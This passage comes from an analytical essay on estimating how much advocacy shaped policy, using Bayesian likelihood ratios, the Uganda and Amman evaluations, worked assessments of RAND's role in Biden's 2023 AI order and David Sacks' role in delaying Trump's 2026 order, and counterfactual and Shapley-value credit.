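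Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the four pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the others. A letter asking for $10 and a speech asking for $10 both come from the same campaign, so the second should add less than it would on its own. Befani suggests weakening the second item by moving its two probabilities closer together. She tries this on a different claim, that the network used its research to request the increase. The letter alone gives a confidence of 0.980. Adding the minutes raises this to 0.9997 if the two are treated as independent, but only to 0.993 with her adjustment.

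An assessor could be nearly certain that the network had some influence without knowing whether it made a large difference. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the research organisation that ran the Uganda evaluation, notes that the method can't estimate the net effect of an effort. According to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, the network appears to have "accelerated and shaped" the decision. If the board would have chosen $10 a few months later anyway, the network gained local people a few months of extra income. To tell whether the effect was larger than that, an assessor needs evidence of what the board had planned beforehand.

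### Chains of steps

In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani says the evaluators couldn't talk to some people who might have given them stronger evidence. This lowered their confidence in some steps of the claim, and therefore in the whole claim, because they followed the rule that confidence in the whole should never exceed confidence in the weakest step.

As an upper limit, the rule is correct, because a chain can't be more likely to hold than any one of its links. But people can easily mistake the limit for the answer. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an official read a memo, 80% sure that the memo persuaded the official, and 70% sure that the official's advice then changed the rule. The weakest-link rule gives at most 70%. If the three steps are independent, the chance that all of them happened is:

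**0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504**

So the claim that the memo changed the rule in this way is about as likely to be true as false, although each step looks probable on its own. With five steps at 90% each, the weakest-link rule allows a probability of up to 90%, whereas multiplying the steps gives 59%.

Multiplication can also mislead if the steps aren't independent. The three figures alone are compatible with a probability of anywhere from 40% to 70% for the whole chain, depending on how much the steps overlap. An assessor can avoid this problem by estimating how likely each step is, assuming that the earlier steps happened. If 80% is the chance that the memo persuaded an official who had read it, and 70% is the chance that a persuaded official's advice changed the rule, multiplying is right.

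The two rules give nearly the same result if one step is much weaker than the rest. In the Amman case, a set of interview guides appeared to contain text copied from a draft toolkit, and the city's strategy contained text copied from the recommendations brief, so the evaluators were practically certain of both steps. They were only 79% confident of the step in between, that researchers had used those guides in the work that led to the brief. Multiplying the three confidence levels also gives about 79%. The evaluators' best evidence for the middle step was that someone had last opened the files around the time the fieldwork began. One good witness to the fieldwork could have raised the overall confidence a lot, while more evidence of copying would have added almost nothing.

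A chain describes only one way a memo may have influenced a rule, and there may be others. If the official ignored the memo but the minister's adviser read a copy, the original chain is wrong even though the memo still mattered. Assessors should therefore leave unnecessary detail out of a claim, because each added detail could be wrong.

### What selective disclosure does to the odds

Selective disclosure can invalidate the calculation even if every document is genuine. Suppose a group has had ten meetings about a policy. Each meeting had a 50% chance of producing something striking, such as an email from an official praising the group's wording, if the group influenced the policy, and a 10% chance if it didn't, because some officials are polite to everyone.

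If the assessor picks one meeting at random and finds a striking email, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which raises a confidence of 50% to 83%.

Now suppose that the group picks the meeting. It can show a striking email as long as at least one of the ten meetings produced one. If the meetings are independent, the chance of this is:

- with influence: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%
- without influence: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%

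The ratio is now only about 1.5, and a confidence of 50% rises to just 61%. The email is exactly the same, but a group with no influence would probably have had one to show too. The more meetings the group can choose from, the less its best email is worth:

| Meetings to choose from | Ratio for the best email | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 70% |
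| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 53% |

An assessor who sees all ten meetings can do much better, because the unremarkable ones are evidence too. Each of those has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If one meeting produced a striking email and nine didn't, the combined ratio is about 0.025, or 40 to 1 against influence, even though the group would have put that email on its website. With these figures, the full record favours influence only if at least three of the ten meetings were striking.

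The loss is smaller if the meetings aren't independent. Ten meetings with the same friendly official may give the group only two or three separate chances of getting a striking email. But an assessor often won't know how many meetings there were or how similar they were, and should then assume that the group had plenty to choose from.

The best remedy is for the assessor to choose which evidence to examine. If the group logged its meetings as they happened, the assessor can draw a few entries at random and ask for everything about them, which is less work than reading the whole archive and exposes fewer officials. If the group refuses, the assessor should treat whatever it offers as the most favorable of many examples. Befani's simpler warning sign is a set of evidence with nothing against the claim, which should make a reviewer ask what is missing.

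The same arithmetic applies to whole projects. According to IIED, the Ugandan network thought the permit decision was a good example of its work. Because the network picked this success from an unknown number of attempts, it is weak evidence of how influential the network usually is, though the evidence about the permits themselves is unaffected. The same caution applies to CeSIA's section in the UNESCO report and to any AI company's one published policy success.

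### Are the probabilities just opinions?

The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. Nobody has observed enough ministries receiving memos to calculate these probabilities from data, so a figure such as 0.05 for the Ugandan minutes is a personal judgement. Fairfield and Charman support formal analysis in principle, but they admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and doubt that the full method is practical for complicated cases. The World Bank's evaluators recommend leaving numbers out of final reports unless there is a meaningful way to estimate them, and using phrases such as "very probably" instead. Some evaluators go further and regard assessing advocacy as more a matter of judgement than of method.

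Evaluators who leave out the numbers are still making a judgement. Anyone who calls a matching phrase "strong evidence" assumes that the match would be unlikely by coincidence, but readers can't tell how unlikely. Unaided judgement can also be badly wrong. Befani describes an experiment in which people drew twelve balls from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly blue. Those who drew eight red and four blue thought, on average, that there was a 70% chance they had the mostly red bag, when the correct answer was 97%. People may instead overestimate the evidence for a claim they want to believe.

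Assessors can make the numbers less arbitrary by using ranges. Befani matches phrases to ranges, so that "high confidence" means 0.85 to 0.95. An assessor might start with 0.5 confidence in a claim, have high confidence that a trace would appear if the claim is true, and put the chance at only 0.01 to 0.05 if it is false. Finding the trace would then raise the assessor's confidence in the claim to between 0.94 and 0.99, so the exact figures hardly matter. With weaker evidence, say 0.50 to 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.15 to 0.30 if it is false, the result is between 0.62 and 0.82, and reporting only the midpoint would hide real uncertainty.

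Independent raters also help, particularly because organizations often assess their own influence. An internal IIED team assessed the influence of a network that IIED led, and the World Bank assessed its own influence. Several people with no stake in the answer could estimate the probabilities before seeing one another's figures. If they disagree, they can explain their reasons and estimate again, as in the Delphi method, a standard way of gathering expert opinion. For a claim about AI policy, the raters might include a former official from the ministry, a lobbyist from another field and someone who opposed the policy. Their agreement wouldn't be proof, because they may share a mistaken belief about how ministries work.

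Finally, assessors can publish their assumptions. Fairfield and Charman think one of the main uses of formal analysis is to show exactly where two people disagree. Befani printed her estimates for Uganda, so any reader can see how much her conclusion depends on the board minutes, change a figure and recalculate the result within a minute. A critic who thinks her conclusion is wrong has to say which estimate should change and why. Critics would have had nothing specific to dispute if she had written only that the network "very probably" influenced the decision.

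## Two assessments worked through: the US orders of 2023 and 2026

Two presidential orders on AI make good test cases, because their final texts are public and people have made confident claims about who shaped them. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz says RAND, a nonprofit that runs several research centres for the US government, had an "outsized role" in drafting it. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of a milder order, and several news outlets attributed this to his former AI adviser, David Sacks.

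### What people said about RAND's role

Most of the testimony about RAND comes from a December 2023 Politico story by Brendan Bordelon. Cruz relied on that story in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September.

The story drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, where Matheny said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Matheny was talking to colleagues, although Cruz's letter calls the remark an open admission. He had no reason to impress Congress or the press, though the head of an organisation may still exaggerate its achievements to staff. He spoke before anyone could see the final order, so he couldn't have adjusted his account to fit it. The remark is good evidence that RAND gave some help, but "helped draft" could mean writing a whole section or commenting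 on one sentence.

A researcher gave Politico more detail, saying that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and others there had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. This is the best testimony available if the researcher saw those drafts, but it adds little to Matheny's remark if the researcher heard about them from RAND staff. Cruz's letter doesn't explain how the researcher knew.

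RAND's spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND was facing criticism over its donors at the time and had reason to make its role sound small, so this description is credible as a minimum. It doesn't necessarily contradict the researcher, because a long, early memo of proposed clauses could be both "initial recommendations" and "substantial" drafts. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but Alstott could still have had a large one.

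Cruz added his own argument that the order captures all six policy recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He opposed the order and accused the administration of wanting to use it to restrict speech, so he had an interest in making RAND's influence look large. But anyone can check his claim by comparing the order with the recommendations.

### Comparing the order with RAND's testimony

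The official was Alstott, who put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The order's official text is *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The last row of this table combines Alstott's two proposals on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
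| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced AI chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners had to report clusters above a different threshold. The planned identity checks covered only foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold had to report their security measures, but the order set no minimum standard |
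| Independent assessors must check these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers had to report the results of safety tests. Nobody gained the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | Developers had to report to the government, but the reporting rules contained no safe harbour |
| Gene synthesis suppliers must check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | Officials had to write a screening framework and tie federal research funding to it |

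The order therefore covered most of Alstott's subjects, but "all six" is an overstatement because it usually required companies only to provide information where he wanted them to meet a standard. The order may be weaker partly because a president can require only so much without a new law, so the differences aren't strong evidence that officials ignored RAND either.

The larger problem with Cruz's comparison is that Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. The order was very long and many agencies had to review it, so the testimony could hardly have been the source of its main ideas. Alstott was more likely repeating ideas the White House already had, but we can't tell from his testimony whether they came from RAND. RAND may have given the White House these ideas privately before he presented them in public. Or officials may have reached them without RAND, and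 Alstott, who had worked in the White House science office and on the National Security Council, may have known or guessed what they were planning.

RAND's earlier testimony is more useful. In March 2023, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* that the government consider tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for, but he proposed no thresholds. In June, Matheny (2023) asked in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* for compulsory reporting of large computing clusters, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. RAND had therefore publicly proposed the main reporting rule, with the same threshold for training runs, four months before Biden signed the order. Cruz's case would have been stronger if he had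 cited the June testimony.

The shared threshold of 10²⁶ was better evidence in 2023 than it would be now, because Biden's order hadn't yet made the number standard. But it was still an obvious choice. Alstott described it as several times larger than any previous AI system, and an official who wanted a rule for the next generation of models could easily have picked the next power of ten.

RAND's other numbers don't match the order's. Matheny's threshold for reporting a cluster was 1,000 chips and Alstott's was 10,000. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵, so a cluster would have needed something like 100,000 chips to reach it. The order also didn't adopt Matheny's threshold of 100 billion parameters.

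Some of the order's most distinctive details appear in none of the three testimonies. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also counted machines as a cluster only if they shared a data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. If that unusual definition came from RAND, RAND contributed much more than a round number for a threshold.

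RAND's personal ties to the White House are harder to interpret. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, brought in the academic Ben Buchanan to help craft its AI policy. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior staff. Such ties make it more likely that a RAND draft reached the officials writing the order, but also that those officials would have written similar rules without it, since they had worked with the same people on the same problems. Because the ties raise both probabilities, they should change the likelihood ratio very little.

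### Estimating RAND's influence

A precise claim would be that Alstott and his colleagues sent White House officials written recommendations or draft text on reporting by AI developers before 30 October 2023, and that officials used some of this material in the reporting rules in section 4.2. This claim about uptake could be true even if the rules would have been much the same without RAND.

All the probabilities and ratios below, for both orders, are the author's own judgements. A reasonable prior for this claim is 20% to 40%. RAND had excellent access and a public position on the subject, but companies, agencies and other think tanks were also advising the White House, and officials ignore a lot of advice.

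| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny's remark to colleagues | 2 to 4 | He might have said the same if officials had used RAND's help only in other sections |
| The researcher's account of written drafts | 1.5 to 4 | Strong if first-hand, weak if it came from RAND staff |
| RAND's "initial recommendations" | 1 to 1.5 | Also true if officials ignored the recommendations |
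| The reporting rule and the 10²⁶ threshold in the June testimony | 1.2 to 2 | The number is round, and officials could have taken it from the public testimony |

The ranges for the researcher's account and RAND's statement are low partly because both may overlap with Matheny's remark. Multiplying the low figures gives a combined ratio of 3.6, and multiplying the high ones gives 48. Applied to the prior odds, these produce:

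- low: 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9, or 47%
- high: 0.67 × 48 = 32, or 97%

That range is wide because each end assumes that every estimate is off in the same direction. The geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two odds, gives a single figure of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Officials probably used some of RAND's work in section 4.2.

How much difference it made is another question, and the evidence on it is much thinner. If officials did use RAND's text, there is perhaps a 5% to 20% chance that the order would otherwise have had no rule on reporting large training runs. The chance that some detail of the rule would have been different is much higher, perhaps 50% to 80%. Multiplying by 84% gives:

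- RAND's private help is the reason the rule existed: 4% to 17%
- RAND's private help changed some detail of it: 42% to 67%

RAND therefore probably "shaped" the reporting rules, but they would probably have existed without it. Cruz's phrase "outsized role" could mean that RAND influenced the rules or that they wouldn't have existed without it.

RAND's dated drafts, together with the White House's own draft from just before it received them, would change these figures most. If RAND's text contained the definition of a cluster or the biological threshold before the government's did, the likelihood ratio might be 30, which would raise the 84% to over 99%. If the government's draft already had every threshold before RAND first wrote, the ratio might be one-eighth, and the figure would fall to about 40%. It wouldn't fall further, because RAND could still have changed other parts of the section.

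Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role, and a full answer would identify the people who worked on the order. The papers of a president's closest staff generally become open to freedom of information requests five years after the president leaves office, January 2030 for Biden. But an assessor could already ask the White House science office for anything RAND sent it, or ask the Commerce Department, which had to carry out section 4.2.

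### How the 2026 order was delayed

The order that Trump postponed began as a response to Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds software flaws. Anthropic announced in early April that it wouldn't release the model publicly, because hackers could use it. Events then went roughly as follows.

- *Earlier in May.* According to Encode, the New York Times and Politico reported that the White House was considering an order under which the government would have to test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, compared the process to the approval of new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, as Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, recounts.
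- *The week of 18 May.* Officials briefed Sacks on the order. He told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter window for companies to share their models, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*.
- *Wednesday 20 May.* The White House invited company executives to the signing. That night Sacks began to object that officials could later make the voluntary review mandatory, Pigman reports.
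- *Thursday 21 May.* Sacks phoned Trump in the morning without telling White House staff. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called it off.
- *Monday 1 June.* After officials had worked through the weekend, Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended a meeting on the order, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the revised order that night, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.
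- *Tuesday 2 June.* Aides finished the wording in the morning, and Trump signed the order in private.

On 21 May, Trump told reporters that he delayed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to the Washington Post's report, which also appeared in The Daily Record as *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026).

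### Comparing the May and June texts

A draft of the postponed order leaked within a day or so, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Placed beside the signed version in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), it is almost identical. Most of the changes are trivial, such as writing out "United States" in full and correcting a misnumbered paragraph. Only two could matter:

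| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| How long the government may have a model before other trusted partners get it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who speaks for the Commerce Department when agencies consult each other | The director of its standards institute | The commerce secretary, through that director |

The lobbying firm BGR identified the same two changes. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the shorter window "a minor win" for the technology industry. Cooksey thinks Sacks may have won a delay, but "he lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document.

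In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer", saying companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Whether he was right depends on how long the government would have kept each model under the May draft, which set a maximum of 90 days and made participation voluntary. The day before the planned signing, a Washington Post source said companies were expected to give the government about two weeks. If so, the shorter maximum changed little at first, though it did stop later officials from asking for three months.

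The 30 days end when a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may have it for some time before the public does. Many news reports wrongly said that the period ends at public release.

The leaked draft may not have been the version waiting for Trump's signature. It is dated "May XX", and officials were still discussing details on the Wednesday, so somebody may have changed the number that night.

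### Did Sacks secure a voluntary scheme?

An anonymous source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*) that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework "as some pushed to make it mandatory", and agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models. Axios also reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

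The voluntary framework can't have resulted from the cancelled signing, because the leaked May draft was already voluntary. Its clause against mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits is word for word the same as the one in the order Trump signed. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, also described the vetting as voluntary on 20 May, before the cancellation. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the testing in the earlier draft mandatory, which is wrong about the leaked text.

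Axios' source could still be right about an earlier stage. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, citing CNN, reports that the order would originally have compelled companies to share their models. Someone had changed that by 20 May. It may have been Sacks and Baasch, but it may equally have been the companies or Wiles, who had publicly rejected Hassett's comparison with drug approval. Drafts from the first half of May would show when the change happened, and the comments on them might show who asked for it.

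Sacks may also have kept the framework voluntary after 21 May, when it was under pressure from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters who had called for mandatory testing. But to credit him with this, an assessor would need evidence that someone involved in the redrafting seriously tried to make the scheme mandatory. Axios reported that "some pushed" without naming anyone or giving a date.

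Sacks also wrote that, in discussions he took part in, people had agreed that the order would cover only models with a meaningful jump in cyber capabilities, not minor updates. The signed order doesn't include this limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define the models it covers at all. Like the May draft, the order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, using a classified test. If Sacks did get this agreement, it is a private understanding that a later official could ignore and that comparing drafts would not reveal.

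### Why Trump called off the signing

Sacks' call is the best-supported of the reported interventions. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that he spoke to Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Officials who had spent weeks preparing the order had some reason to blame an outsider, but Sacks has confirmed that he took part in discussions about it.

The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker because of denials that either man spoke to Trump before he decided not to sign. Axios reported only that the conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so a call on Thursday morning could have come after the decision. But the denials contradict the sources of Semafor and the Washington Post, and a phone log with call times would probably show who is right.

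Trump's dislike of regulation, which one source called the main reason for the cancellation, can't by itself explain the timing. His staff had already sent the invitations, and twelve days later he signed nearly the same text. It probably does explain why a late objection worked on him. Without any calls, it would explain the cancellation only if he first looked closely at the order on Thursday morning.

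Splits among his staff are a more serious rival explanation. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had been competing to lead the testing of AI models, and people in the industry questioned why the Treasury should coordinate the repair of software flaws. One of the two real changes in the signed order gave the commerce secretary a formal place in the consultations, as one would expect if the dispute was still going on. But this was a small concession, because the Treasury kept its role and the National Security Agency kept the final decision about which models the order covers. If the dispute had been the main obstacle, officials would probably have changed more of the text to settle it.

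The splits also helped the callers. Semafor's sources said that Musk and others succeeded because they had sympathisers at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. If they were right, the splits and the calls worked together, and neither can be singled out as the real cause.

Some reports said Trump cancelled because the most senior executives couldn't come, but that is hard to reconcile with what happened next. Instead of setting another date to sign the same text, White House aides reopened it, and Trump eventually signed with no executives present.

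Trump's explanation resembles what Sacks reportedly told him about China and innovation, but this is only slight evidence that Sacks persuaded him. The May draft also opened by praising America's lead in AI and its refusal to "stifle this innovation", so Trump might well have used the same argument if he had cancelled for another reason.

### Estimating Sacks' influence

The claim to test is that the objections Sacks raised with Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning led Trump to call off a signing that would otherwise have gone ahead that day. Musk, Zuckerberg and the staff may also have contributed, but the claim is false if Trump would have cancelled without hearing from Sacks.

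An assessor who knew only that Trump had cancelled the signing might put the chance of this at 15% to 35%. Sacks was an obvious person to object, but presidents postpone signings for many reasons.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' reports that Sacks' call derailed the order | 3 to 8 | Several outlets carried them, but perhaps from the same few people |
| The reversal came after the invitations and within hours of his objections | 1.5 to 3 | Absent executives would also cause a late cancellation |
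| Trump's stated reason resembles Sacks' argument | 1.1 to 1.5 | Trump might have said this anyway |
| Trump approved a text with a shorter window after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone | 1.2 to 2 | Fits Sacks' earlier request, but companies had asked for the same thing |
| Other sources blamed Trump's dislike of regulation or absent executives | 0.5 to 0.8 | Counts against the claim, though these may have been extra reasons |

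All the reports about the call count as one piece of evidence, because nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether their sources overlap. The combined ratio is between about 3 and 58. Applied to the prior odds, this gives:

- low: 0.18 × 3.0 = 0.52, or 34%
- high: 0.54 × 58 = 31, or 97%

The geometric midpoint is about 4 to 1, or 80%. The same claim about Musk or Zuckerberg should get a much lower probability, because fewer reports single them out and both sides agree only that a conversation took place.

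If Sacks did stop the signing, he probably also helped to shorten the window, since Trump would otherwise have signed the version in front of him. Suppose there is a 75% to 90% chance that the copy prepared for 21 May still gave the government up to 90 days. Multiplying by 80% gives a 60% to 72% chance that his objections helped turn 90 days into 30. Others contributed too. The companies had pressed for 14 days, and WIRED's sources said Trump agreed once he felt that industry accepted 30. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 30 days as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to industry. There would also have been no window if Wiles and Bessent hadn't revived the order.

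A record of when Trump decided and when he spoke with Sacks would change the 80% most. Accounts differ on whether Sacks first reached him on Wednesday night or Thursday morning, so the record would have to cover both. If Trump told his staff to cancel before he had heard from Sacks, the claim is almost certainly false. If the record showed only that he had decided before the Thursday call, the claim could still be true, because Sacks may have persuaded him the night before. A likelihood ratio of one-twentieth for that evidence would reduce the 80% to about 17%. A staff member's note from Thursday morning showing that Trump still meant to sign until Sacks called might have a ratio of 10, which would raise the 80% to about 98%.

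A call to the president's mobile phone may not appear in any White House log, so messages between staff could be more useful. The companies also hold the invitations and the cancellation emailed to their executives, and the times on those emails would narrow down when Trump changed his mind.

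## Judging whether the influence did good

RAND probably shaped the reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order, and Sacks probably stopped Trump from signing his own order in May 2026. We can't infer from either finding whether the public is better off. An assessor could be certain that a memo changed a law and still think the law does harm, so the value of the change needs a separate estimate.

The usual starting point is the counterfactual. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with a quote from the philosopher William MacAskill, who treats the counterfactual as the measure of how much good someone achieves. Splitting a policy's counterfactual effect into parts helps because people who disagree about the total often disagree about only one part.

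### Building the estimate

**expected value = chance of making the difference × (yearly effect × years in force + lasting effects)**

The yearly effect is how much better the policy is than whatever would have existed without the work, and it is negative if the policy is worse. Lasting effects, such as later laws that copy the policy or opponents who organise against it, continue after the policy ends.

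The yearly effect is usually the hardest part to agree on. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On certain assumptions, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and slower development, his estimate falls to about 7%. If a policy moved the world a hundredth of the way between these situations, and each step helped equally, it would cut the risk by 0.38 percentage points, which would be an enormous achievement. Someone who thinks the current risk is only 1% would value the same policy far less, even if they agreed about who brought the policy about.

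Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so it was in force for just under 15 months. The rule on reporting large training runs was in force for only about a year, because the Commerce Department had 90 days to introduce it.

Let one point be the good that the reporting rule would do in a typical year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that RAND's private help is the reason the rule existed, which is near the middle of the earlier estimate of 4% to 17%. The other figures are purely illustrative. If RAND's help was the reason, its effects were:

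| Effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was in force | 1 year × 1 point | +1.0 |
| Later laws copied it | 20% chance × 5 years × 1 point | +1.0 |
| A backlash delayed a stronger federal law | 10% chance × 2 years × 3 points | −0.6 |
| Total | | +1.4 |

Multiplying the total by 10% gives 0.14 points, equivalent to about seven weeks of the rule. A fuller estimate would also include the more likely case that RAND's help changed only a detail, such as a threshold.

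The result depends heavily on the chance of a backlash. If that chance were 50% instead of 10%, the last effect would be −3 points and the total would be −1, so RAND's help would have done more harm than good. The break-even chance is one in three. The 10% at the start, which process tracing helps to estimate, affects only the size of the result, not whether it is positive or negative. An assessor who spends months establishing that RAND wrote a clause and then guesses at the chance of a backlash has therefore put the most effort into the less important estimate.

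The first row is probably generous too. Few if any models released that year crossed the reporting threshold, although companies also had to report plans to train models that would. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting regulations in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when Trump revoked the order.

### How long policy wins last

If the order had stayed in force for five years, the first row of the table would have been worth almost five points instead of one. A president can revoke an order alone, but repealing a federal law takes both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A behind-the-scenes adviser who can get the same clause into an order or a law should therefore value the law several times more highly, unless it is much less likely to pass.

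Revoking an order doesn't necessarily undo all its effects. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute days after Biden signed the order. Trump's officials took "safety" out of the institute's name in June 2025 but kept it running. California's 2025 AI safety law, passed eight months after the order was revoked, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The institute and the California threshold count towards the order's value only if they wouldn't have happened without it.

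The same caution applies to a policy still in force. As with the gorilla permits in Uganda, advocates who merely sped up a decision get credit only for the time they saved, even if the policy lasts for decades.

Political support also affects how long a policy lasts. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that a policy closely tied to one party is at least likely to return when that party does. He thinks that after the Paris summit of February 2025, Republicans punished AI safety for its association with Democrats, while Democrats didn't care enough to defend it. Few Democrats objected when Vice President Vance disavowed safety as a theme in Paris. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. On this account, the order was fragile because its supporters had persuaded few people other than officials.

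Sometimes nobody outside government can tell how much a policy does while it is in force. Trump's 2026 order called for a voluntary process for testing powerful models. The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sacks and the companies won a shorter testing window, but an outsider can't tell how much that reduced safety without knowing what the tests are.

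### Sharing the credit

As in the deadline example, the counterfactual effects of several groups don't have to add up to 100%. If three groups were each necessary for a law to pass, each can truthfully claim 100% of the effect, for a total of 300%. If two groups worked on a law and either would have been enough, neither can claim any of the effect, because the law would have passed without that group.

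The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing credit that always adds up to 100%. Imagine the groups joining the campaign one at a time. Write down how much each one adds at the moment it joins, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. In symbols, group *i*'s share is:

**share of *i* = sum over every set *S* of the other groups of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]**

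Here *n* is the number of groups, |*S*| is the number of groups in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is what those groups would achieve on their own.

Three necessary groups can join in six possible orders. In each order, the law passes only when the last group joins, so that group gets all the credit. Each group comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit overall. If either of two groups would have been enough alone, the first to join gets the credit, and each is first in half the orders. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus and would each get half the credit.

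An official often belongs in the calculation too. Suppose only one official can change the rule, and either of two nonprofits could have persuaded that official:

| Case | Counterfactual effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, all necessary | 100% each, 300% in total | 33% each |
| Two groups, either sufficient | 0% each | 50% each |
| One necessary official and two groups, either sufficient | Official 100%, groups 0% | Official 67%, groups 17% each |

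The shares depend on who counts as a separate player. If the two nonprofits in the last row merged, the official and the merged nonprofit would both be necessary and get half each, so the merger would raise the nonprofits' combined credit from a third to a half. In a larger example from Sempere, a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one player, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. Anyone who divides credit for an AI law has to make the same arbitrary choice about whether to count the European Commission as one player or fifteen.

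### When the Shapley value misleads a funder

Sempere wants donors to choose projects by their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect, and gives a good example. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice expects Bob to give to the large project, her $1,000 completes it and has a counterfactual effect of 15, so she gives to it too. Bob reasons the same way. Together they do 15 units of good, when they could have done 20 by funding the two small projects. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so choosing by Shapley value would lead them to fund the small ones.

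But this works only if both switch. If Bob has already committed his money to the large project and Alice follows her Shapley value, she leaves that project half-funded and useless. Her small project does 10 units of good, so the total falls from 15 to 10. Alice's best choice depends on whether Bob will respond to her, which neither measure shows. If she can phone him, the counterfactual effect of the call is 5 units.

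Redundant work is a worse problem. Suppose two nonprofits are already pressing for a reporting deadline, and either would succeed alone. A third that joins them gets a Shapley share of 33%, but the money a funder spends on it doesn't change the outcome. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* also recommended Shapley values at first, but its author accepted a reader's objection that they were the wrong tool and edited the post.

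The Shapley value is more useful for judging what people have already done, especially if it was harmful. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model. Each person's counterfactual effect is zero, because the other nine would have done the same damage. The Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all lobbied for lighter European duties on general-purpose systems. If lobbying by any one of them would have been enough, none had a counterfactual effect, but it would be odd to conclude that none was responsible for the result.

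### The argument that quiet work backfired

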